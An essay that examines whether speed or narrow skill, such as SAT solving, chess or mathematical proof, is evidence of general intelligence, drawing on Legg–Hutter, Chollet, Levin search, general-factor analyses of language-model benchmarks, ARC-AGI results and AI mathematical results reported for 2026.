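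Someone could favor SAT solvers by designing a reference machine that produces the whole SAT environment from a single three-bit instruction. The environment's weight would then be 1/8, and a perfect solver's score would rise from almost zero to at least 0.125. Hibbard (2008) showed that the Legg–Hutter measure is biased unless the choice of machine is constrained. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) went further and called Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped invent it.

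Legg and Hutter anticipated this problem. They found that the ranking of some very simple agents did not change much between natural choices of machine, and they suggested picking the universal machine with the fewest internal states, a suggestion Hibbard repeats in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Any rule of this kind would exclude a machine plainly rigged by having SAT built in, so a narrow solver's low score is unlikely to depend much on the choice of machine. But the measure can't settle which of two broad agents is more intelligent when their scores are close and they are good at different things, since two equally natural machines might rank them differently.

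### How much did the builders supply?

When Deep Blue won a game of chess, it was partly using work its programmers had done years before. Yudkowsky remarked that the programmers had to build Deep Blue only once, although the program had to search for good moves in every game. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this distinction. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. The calculation accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes Chollet's definition.

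Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game. One started with only the rules and played 100 practice games, while the other started with a library of expert openings and played 10 million. By Chollet's definition, the first program is much more intelligent because it reached the same skill with far less practice and prior knowledge.

A SAT solver does badly by this standard, however fast it is. Solving 1,000 unrelated formulas does not make it better at the next one, because it normally discards the clauses it learned from each. AlphaZero does better, since its training procedure worked for three games, but it needed millions of practice games for each.

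Chollet's approach needs a common unit for built-in knowledge and experience, which is hard to find. For example, it isn't clear how to count what evolution built into a human brain, or how to compare that with an AI model's training on billions of pages of text. Even so, the approach identifies a flaw in using results alone to measure intelligence, since anyone can get a high score on a known task with enough preparation.

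*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) argues that if a system gets only one attempt at a task, with no feedback on the way, it has to be designed for that task in advance. Most AI applications work this way, as does a SAT competition in which solvers get each formula once. To measure ability, a tester has to give the system several trials so that it can learn, and vary them so that it can't memorise the answers.

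Hernández-Orallo gives the example of Talon, a dolphin that got a reward for choosing whichever of two panels had fewer dots. A programmer could easily write software that does this perfectly and scores higher than Talon, but Talon had to work out the task from the rewards.

### Capability and generality

In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues split general intelligence into two quantities. Capability reflects how much a system can do in total, across every level of difficulty. Generality reflects whether it succeeds at all the tasks up to some level of difficulty or only at a scattered few, some easy and some hard.

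Suppose a test has ten kinds of task, each at ten levels of difficulty, for a total of 100 items. One system solves all ten kinds at levels 1 and 2 but nothing harder. Another solves two kinds at all ten levels and nothing else. Both solve 20 items, so they have equal capability. The first system has high generality because an item's difficulty is enough to predict whether the system will solve it. The second has low generality because it may solve a level 10 item and fail a level 1 item of another kind.

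Suppose the specialist could previously solve only the first eight levels of its two kinds of task, and a faster algorithm took it to level 10. Its capability would rise, but its generality would fall, because its successes would be spread over a wider range of difficulty. A speed record can therefore be evidence of greater capability even as the system moves further from general intelligence.

These figures describe a single system, unlike the general factors that psychologists calculate from the scores of a whole population. They depend on which tasks the tester includes, and a test made up entirely of SAT formulas would give a SAT solver high generality. They also depend on how the tester defines difficulty. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo defines it as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable method for the task, including the steps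 spent trying out and checking methods. The difficulty of sorting, for example, is how hard it is to come up with a way of sorting lists, even though using that method on a long list may take a computer many steps.

### A universal solver that is only too slow

So far, speed on one kind of problem looks like a poor measure of intelligence. The best argument for taking speed seriously starts from Leonid Levin's paper on NP-completeness, which also sketched a program that can handle any search problem, called a universal solver.

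The method is to run every possible program side by side and test whatever they produce. Short programs get more computing time than long ones, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share. Somewhere on the list is the best possible solver for the problem at hand. If that solver, A, is ℓ(A) bits long, it gets about one part in 2^ℓ(A) of the time. As Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, explain, this gives the bound:

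time for the universal solver ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × time for A

Levin's solver can therefore match the best specialist solver in chess, proteins or logic to within a constant factor, without any knowledge of those fields. The factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it can be enormous. If the best solver is 100 bits long and takes a millionth of a second, the universal solver may need 2¹⁰⁰ times as long, or about 40 quadrillion years. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen characters of text, whereas the source code of a modern SAT solver runs to thousands of lines.

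This changes what there is to learn. If a problem has a reliable test, even a completely ignorant program will solve it eventually, so a better-informed program can't have an advantage in whether it succeeds. It can only succeed sooner. Achille and Soatto, who work at Amazon Web Services, conclude that learning in such cases consists of saving time, and they give an equation for how much:

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

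Here h is the sequence of steps that solves the task and D is the data the system learned from. I(h : D) is the number of bits they share, meaning how much shorter the description of h becomes given D. Each shared bit halves the search. In the example above, if past experience supplies 80 of the 100 bits, the factor falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2²⁰, and the universal solver needs about one second instead of 40 quadrillion years.

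The speedup comes from reusing parts of old solutions. A mathematician who often repeats the same steps may turn them into a named theorem, which takes one line to cite. New proofs that need those steps are then shorter, so a search that tries short proofs first reaches them earlier. Hints work the same way. Ten well-chosen bits in a prompt can make a search about 1,024 times faster.

Achille and Soatto also correct for luck when a program makes random choices, because a quick success that came from a lucky guess is no evidence of a good method. They divide the number of steps by the probability of the path the program took. Suppose a program has to find a string of n binary digits and guesses the first k before searching for the rest. If it guesses correctly, it needs only 2^(n−k) steps, but the probability of guessing correctly is 1/2^k. Dividing the steps by that probability gives 2^n,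 whatever the value of k.

Achille and Soatto's equation closely ties intelligence to speed on unforeseen tasks. If the builders know the task in advance, they can install the best solver and so supply all 100 bits themselves. The system will then be as fast as possible on that task without having learned anything that would help with another. A SAT solver's speed shows that somebody knew a great deal about SAT. Only speed on tasks its builders had not expected would show that the solver contains knowledge useful for problems in general. A new formula of a familiar type doesn't count as unforeseen, since the builders prepared for the whole type.

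Achille and Soatto also prove a limit on learning from a narrow source. If a program of k bits can describe the process that generates the tasks, past examples can supply at most k bits of help with the next one. Random SAT formulas come from a very short program, so the benefit of studying more of them must run out. In human writing, by contrast, the information that one stretch of text shares with the next appears to grow as roughly the 0.8th power of their length, so doubling the length raises it by about 74%. If other real-world data follows this pattern, as Achille and Soatto assume, a system that learns from broad experience can keep getting faster at new tasks.

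Achille and Soatto's equation applies only where a test can confirm that an answer is correct. They acknowledge that most real problems also require learning from uncertain evidence what a good answer would be. Without such a test, a system can fail by giving a wrong answer as well as by taking too long.

### Savants

Even on problems with a perfect test, a high score may not be evidence of learning. Achille and Soatto warn that with enough computing power a system can become a "savant", which finds correct answers by brute force without gaining any insight it could use elsewhere.

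If an untrained search for a solution would take 2⁴⁰ steps, a system allowed only 2²⁰ steps has to learn 20 bits from its training data to succeed. With 2³⁰ steps it needs 10 bits, and with 2⁴⁰ it needs none. All three systems solve the problem, but they have learned different amounts. Chess is an extreme case because a search through every possible continuation would eventually find the best move, so training is needed only to save time.

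A graph of accuracy against model size can therefore mislead. Scores may rise because larger models have learned more or because they can search more. Achille and Soatto propose measuring success per unit of time or computation, and training models with a penalty for taking longer. The penalty forces a model to extract reusable information from its data, since that is its only way to save steps.

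A million processors can make a search up to a million times faster, about the same speedup as 20 bits of shared information would give. Timing the search doesn't reveal which one caused the speedup. A fast result is hard to interpret without knowing how much computation it took and whether the system is also fast at other things. This warning is theoretical. Achille and Soatto note that current models still follow the trends expected from efficient learning. The savant appears only as the computation budget approaches what a search without any learning would need.

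### Should AI aim to be general at all?

If general solvers are so much slower, it may be better to build specialists. Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue for this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization*. They want AI research to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills.

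They first argue that people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, but ordinary computers play much better. Carlsen is only good at chess by human standards, they say, and people think they are general because they can't see the tasks they are hopeless at. Evolution made us good at walking, seeing and planning because our survival depended on them.

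They also argue that a system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each. Training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse when the tasks compete for the same capacity. AlphaFold made its great advance in predicting protein structures because its designers concentrated on that problem. An AI that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would probably do worse than specialists at each.

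Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected LeCun's view in December 2025, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. In Hassabis's view, a general intelligence must be able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, but it need not be good at everything at once. He thinks human brains meet that standard. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that brains never have unlimited time or memory, and that under real conditions people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

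Both points can be true, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn in principle, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can do with the resources it has. Levin's universal solver illustrates the difference. It can solve any problem whose solutions can be tested, but would take longer than the age of the universe on most of them. But requiring a system to solve most possible problems is a harsh standard, because almost all of them have no pattern and nobody needs to solve them. A system that could learn every job people do would be general in the sense that matters to most employers, even if it could solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

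The same difficulty affects Goldfeder and colleagues' use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single method is best for every problem. The theorem shows that a method must exploit some structure to do well, but not that the structure must be confined to one field. Algebra, programming and physics may share enough structure that learning one saves time on the others. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a broad system could match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Much of the dispute is then about whether the specialists should be separate programs or parts of one system.

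The measure that Goldfeder and colleagues propose is also incomplete, because it covers only useful tasks but doesn't define usefulness. Two testers could choose different tasks and reach different verdicts. But Goldfeder and colleagues rightly focus, as Chollet does, on how quickly a system becomes good at something new, so doubling a chess engine's speed would not count as progress.

How much a general system loses to specialists depends on how much information different tasks share. Protein folding and laundry folding probably share very little, but two branches of mathematics may share a lot. In theory, each shared bit changes the time by a factor of two, but the number of shared bits has to be measured in experiments on people and machines.

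## Do narrow skills go together with general ability in people and in AI models?

In people, abilities that seem unrelated tend to go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in classics generally did well in French, English and mathematics, and were better than average at telling musical notes apart. He suggested that all these tasks draw on one general intelligence, or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises later research, which found that scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively, that a single general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, and that people's scores on that factor predict how they do in education and at work.

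It is therefore reasonable to guess that someone who solves puzzles quickly is bright. The guess is more reliable when the correlations are stronger.

### How well do speed and chess predict intelligence?

A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of r also gives the chance that the better of two random people on one measure is the better on the other:

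chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Measure | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that the better scorer is the more intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time and similar speed tests | 0.24 | 58% |
| Inspection time | 0.30 | 60% |
| Inspection time, corrected | 0.51 | 67% |
| Chess skill, young players | 0.32 | 60% |
| Chess skill, adults | 0.11 | 54% |

The reaction-time figure comes from Sheppard and Vernon's *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (2008), a review of 172 studies with more than 53,000 participants. Inspection time, a measure of perception, is the shortest exposure at which a person can reliably say which of two lines on a screen is longer. Grudnik and Kranzler's *Meta-analysis of the relationship between intelligence and inspection time* (2001) reports an average correlation of 0.30, which rises to 0.51 after correcting for measurement error and for samples, such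 as university students, whose members are unusually alike.

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The correlation was much weaker in adults than in young players. Adults who play seriously have often practised for thousands of hours, and people who were bad at chess may have given up, so intelligence explains less of the difference in skill among those who remain. Guessing that the better of two adult chess players also reasons better is barely more accurate than tossing a coin.

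Speed tests also use very easy questions, which almost everyone would get right with enough time. On hard questions, the relationship between speed and intelligence can reverse. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, studied 650 people who had taken intelligence tests and had their brains scanned, and found that higher scorers took longer on difficult problems. In simulations based on the scans, brain networks whose regions were less synchronised decided prematurely, on less evidence. Some low scorers may also have been quick because they gave up and guessed. A fast answer to a hard question is therefore poor evidence of intelligence unless we know it was right.

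### Skills that stay narrow

Some people have an extraordinary skill without much general ability. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described twins who could name the day of the week for any date across 80,000 years but could not reliably add or subtract. Savants like these are too rare to have much effect on the correlations between narrow skills and general ability.

Training can produce a similar gap in an ordinary person. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, Chase and Faloon had a student practise repeating lists of digits for more than 230 hours. The number of digits the student could remember rose from seven to 79, about as many as professional memory performers manage. When the researchers switched to consonants, the student could remember only about six. The student was a keen runner and had learned to remember groups of digits as race times, which doesn't work for letters.

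In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of whether training in chess, music and working memory has wider benefits. They distinguish near transfer, meaning improvement on similar tasks, from far transfer, meaning improvement on very different ones. Far transfer was small on average and close to zero in the better-designed studies, which gave the comparison group some other engaging activity. In an English trial, researchers randomly assigned 100 primary schools to teach chess for a year or carry on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, the chess pupils were no better at mathematics than the others.

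These results are compatible with Spearman's. Bright children may learn chess faster, which would produce a correlation between chess and school marks even if chess lessons don't improve the marks. A skill is a guide to a person's other abilities only when we don't know of a special reason for it, such as 230 hours of practice. We always know of such a reason for a chess engine or a SAT solver, because somebody built it for the task.

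### Finding a general factor in a table of scores

Researchers now look for general factors among AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, or standard set of test questions, as an exam. Here are invented scores for five language models:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 40 |
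| E | 60 | 50 | 60 |

The usual method has four steps:

1. Rescale each column so that it has an average of zero and the same spread as the others. Otherwise a test with widely scattered marks would dominate.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. Here mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with both coding and chess, and coding and chess have a correlation of 0.7.
3. Look for the weights that turn each model's three results into one overall score, so that the overall scores differ between models as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to one. The result is called the first principal component. In this table the weights are 0.59, 0.57 and 0.57, so it is close to a plain average.
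4. Work out what share of all the variation in the table this one score captures. Here it is 84%.

If every pair among K tests has the same positive correlation r, the first principal component explains a share of (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance in standardized scores. For ten tests, correlations of 0.4 give 46%, which is typical for people, and correlations of 0.8 would give 82%.

Even if a general factor accounts for a large share of the variation in test scores, that doesn't prove that a single ability causes the scores. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern appears if the mind has many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a large sample of them, because the samples for any two tests overlap. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern from the claim that a single thing in the brain produces it, and notes that people who accept the pattern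 still disagree about its cause.

### General factors among language models

Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 language models released from 2019 to 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, because developers rarely test new models on old benchmarks and could not test old models on benchmarks that didn't exist yet. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component of those results captured 90% of the variation, far more than in people.

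This is partly because newer models tend to be better at everything, so a table that mixes old and new ones will show strong correlations between any two tests. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from every benchmark's scores, the share fell to 77%, but the correlations all stayed positive.

Krakauer also split the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks:

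| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to the leading companies starting to specialise after early 2024. Until then, in this account, they had all relied on larger networks and more data, which improved every skill together. One example of specialisation is "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which spend much longer working through a problem before answering. These models gained most on hard mathematics and science.

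The 64% is weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see what chance would produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of about 64% or more, and this would happen more often with only four models. Krakauer accepts that the figure is only descriptive and that the data don't confirm a second factor.

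The fall from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, on five benchmarks with seven models in each, is better supported. But seven is still a small number, and higher scores could also have caused the fall. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models approach full marks their results bunch together, which leaves less of a pattern to find.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After Krakauer removed it, models that did unusually well on graduate science tended to do unusually badly on school arithmetic, with a correlation of −0.80. However, some negative correlations were bound to appear, because the general factor was nearly a plain average of the five tests. Each model's remaining scores therefore add up to about zero, so high scores on some tests must be offset by low scores on others. With five tests, this alone should produce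 an average correlation between tests of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

One factor also accounts for most of the variation in larger tables of model scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 language models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, reports one that accounts for 81.5% across 83 models and six kinds of creative task.

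The research group Epoch AI measured how consistently benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, which means roughly that the better of two models on one benchmark has a 77% chance of being the better on another. The correlation was only slightly higher between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests (0.79), than between benchmarks of different kinds (0.68). Epoch AI warns that the range of model release dates also affects these correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more from test to test.

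### A second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a larger and more varied set of benchmarks, and the first component accounted for only about half the variation in scores. A second component was just strong enough to distinguish from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic was concentrating on coding agents at the time.

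Epoch AI uses this to compare two explanations for the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that models have one underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves everything. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities, because customers want them all and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. The second component slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI considers this evidence weak, and it concerns models from 2024 and 2025.

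If the deep explanation is right, a language model that suddenly improves at mathematics has probably improved at much else, but if the contingent one is right, its developer may simply have trained it more on mathematics. The general factor doesn't show which explanation is right, because it describes models whose developers were trying to improve everything at once.

### Adding a chess engine to the table

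All the models in these studies are language models. Their developers train them first to predict text from a huge range of subjects, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. A model that does well on a law exam has therefore usually also learned from a lot of text about biology and programming.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, compared 4,272 models across 56 school and university subjects. Models that did well in one subject usually did well in the others, with a median correlation of 0.92 between subjects. But about 98% of the models were versions of a fairly small number of related models, modified by hobbyists and other developers. They also ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and larger models tend to do better at everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity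 in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in another large collection of results seemed to mostly reflect model size. People have no equivalent of this, because human brains vary far less in size.

Suppose we add a chess engine to the invented table above. It would score 100 on chess puzzles and zero on mathematics and coding, because it cannot accept the questions as input.

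| | Five language models | With the chess engine |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of mathematics and coding | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correlation of mathematics and chess | 0.80 | −0.39 |
| Correlation of coding and chess | 0.70 | −0.43 |
| Weights in the first component (mathematics, coding, chess) | 0.59, 0.57, 0.57 | 0.63, 0.64, −0.44 |
| Share of the first component | 84% | 73% |

Adding one row reverses two of the correlations. The first component still captures 73% of the variation, but it no longer measures general ability, because doing well at chess now lowers a system's score on it. A component that captures a large share of the variation is therefore evidence of a general factor only if all its weights have the same sign.

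A prediction based on the five language models' scores would also have been very wrong for the engine. Among these models, each extra point in chess goes with 0.8 of a point in mathematics, and the best-fitting straight line predicts a mathematics score of 88 for a system that scores 100 in chess, whereas the engine scores zero. The line still describes the language models, but a chess engine acquires its skill in a different way.

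Adding a single chess engine to a table of 156 language models would hardly change the averages. The general factor would look as strong as before, but it would be useless for predicting what the engine can do. Before using one score to predict another, we have to know how the system achieved the first. Strong results in mathematics are a good reason to expect strong programming from a new language model with the usual broad training, but AlphaGo's success at Go, which Epoch AI uses as an example of a contingent skill, was no reason to expect other abilities.

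Patterns of ability found in people can fail to hold in language models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models puzzles that require completing a pattern in a three-by-three grid. People average about 81% when the pattern consists of shapes, but a small group of volunteers scored only about 44% on a version with letters and symbols. The models generally did better on the symbols than on the shapes. Tests of this kind are among the best single measures of general intelligence in people, but the models' scores on the shapes were almost unrelated to their average on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.09, though ten models are too few to estimate it precisely.

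### A tiny network on a test of general intelligence

A real system has already done what the chess engine does, on a test intended to measure general intelligence. François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence emphasises learning new skills from little experience, created the test, a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. The *Leaderboard* published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence".

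*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It outperformed most language models at the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. ARC Prize gave the paper its top research award for 2025.

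The network makes up for its size by running many times on the same puzzle. As *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) explains, it keeps two sets of numbers, which work roughly like a scratchpad and a draft answer. Writing f for the network, each round has two kinds of update:

scratchpad ← f(scratchpad, draft answer + puzzle)

draft answer ← f(draft answer, scratchpad)

The network updates the scratchpad several times, revises the draft answer once, and then repeats the whole round. Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used separate networks for the two updates, had 27 million parameters, and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. Using one network for both updates made the system smaller and improved its score.

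The Tiny Recursive Model is a narrow system. It cannot read a sentence, and Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate versions for ARC-AGI, Sudoku and mazes. The ARC-AGI version also trained on the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not on the answers it had to find. In a table alongside language models, it would score well on ARC-AGI and zero on law, programming and everything else.

Other small systems also show that a specialist can make considerable progress on these puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde notes that the evaluation puzzles combine concepts in new ways, but that every concept they need also occurs in the training puzzles. A system can therefore prepare for this type of puzzle even though each rule is new. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving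 is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for a short set of instructions that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, guided by pattern detectors that they wrote by hand. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

### ARC-AGI in late 2026

Broadly trained models have since overtaken the specialists. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported in November 2025 that systems built on models from OpenAI and Google had effectively solved ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 took a year longer to solve. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's competition with 91.25% on its hidden puzzles, up from the 2025 winner's 24%. Three other teams passed 85%.

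Small systems improved too, but by less. One with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the same leaderboard for a system built around a language model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model independently write small programs to transform the grids, test them on the examples, and pass their attempts to another copy for revision. The model's general knowledge of programming helps, although Frieder attributes the result to many design choices together, including extra training.

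A moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore come from either a specialist or a general model. So far, known specialists have stayed well below the top scores, but a future one might come closer.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It consists of small video games without instructions, so that the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. Faisal gives these results for December 2026:

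| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapted setup lets a model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The company did not understand why the model scored so low on simple puzzle games. The scores tripled once OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condense its history when it got too long. Much of the apparent gap between the model's mathematical and general ability came from a test that discarded its earlier reasoning.

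## Does skill at mathematics and puzzles carry over to other work?

According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026), it had become clear by mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Language models, rather than dedicated solvers, produced the best-known results, so they are a good test of whether superhuman skill in one field comes with ability in others.

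### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the answer. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, equal to a century of continuous work by one agent. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, by the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026), puts the computing cost at $15 million or more. The proof is 166 pages long, and OpenAI's model also checked the result in Lean, a program that tests every step of a formal proof.

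The agents built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can develop even without an outside force.

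OpenAI's next release covered far more ground. On 6 October it posted 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, all by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give these figures:

| | October release |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with results | 372 (9%) |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Special cases solved | Another 27% |
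| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Results that are counterexamples | 21% |
| Typical computing per result | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro, very roughly $100–$1,000 |

The model fully solved about 6% of the problems on the list. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day and repaired 14 others. For most problems, the model got only one prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

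One result concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The interesting zeros all lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at each edge. The model proved in 199 pages that there are no zeros beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8. The proof took longer than the usual three hours. The mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

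Another paper showed that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The obvious way to extend that result to fractions was to define the whole numbers suitably in terms of fractions. Nobody had managed this, and the model's proof does not require it.

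### Why a language model's proofs are different evidence

SAT solvers settled the Pythagorean triples problem and Keller's conjecture only after people had written each question as a formula, so their success was evidence that they could solve formulas like those. In the October release, nobody built a separate translation for each of the 4,000 problems. A person gave the model a problem, and the model had to find an approach, carry it out and write it up.

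About four fifths of the October results were general proofs rather than counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object, such as a graph with an unexpected property, so a program can sometimes find one by searching through candidates, but a general proof usually has to cover infinitely many cases with one argument.

By Achille and Soatto's reasoning, speed is evidence of reusable knowledge only when the builders could not prepare for the task. Open problems are a good source of such tasks because they have no known solutions that could have been in the training data. But OpenAI could still prepare its model for mathematics as a whole, so the results are strong evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar mathematics and weaker evidence about anything else.

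OpenAI's public models can also do many other kinds of work. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data, and building and testing websites. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. No chess engine or SAT solver has a similar range. But this range doesn't show that skill at mathematics produced the other skills, since OpenAI could have trained the model for office work too.

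### Why mathematics suits AI

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem on each attempt. If its attempts are independent, 300 of them give it a 95% chance of at least one correct proof. The extra attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one succeeded, and in mathematics the proof checker Lean can do that automatically. A company that wants a good marketing plan could also ask for 300 drafts, but someone would have to read them and might choose the wrong one.

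Attempts at proofs are also cheap, because a failed one uses only computing time. If the failures in October cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent between $0.4 million and $4 million on all 4,000 problems, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each one on which it got a result. A failed drug trial or a collapsed bridge costs much more, and it may be years before anyone can try again.

A developer can also train a model on millions of mathematics problems with known answers, rewarding it for each correct one without paying an expert to read its work. This is one reason to expect models to be better at mathematics than at jobs whose results are hard to judge.

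We should also read the headlines with the failures in mind. OpenAI published its successes on 372 problems, and the roughly 3,600 failures did little harm. An employee who succeeded at 9% of assigned tasks would soon lose the job. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because experts had failed to solve these problems, whereas most employees do work that somebody already knows how to do.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

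Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

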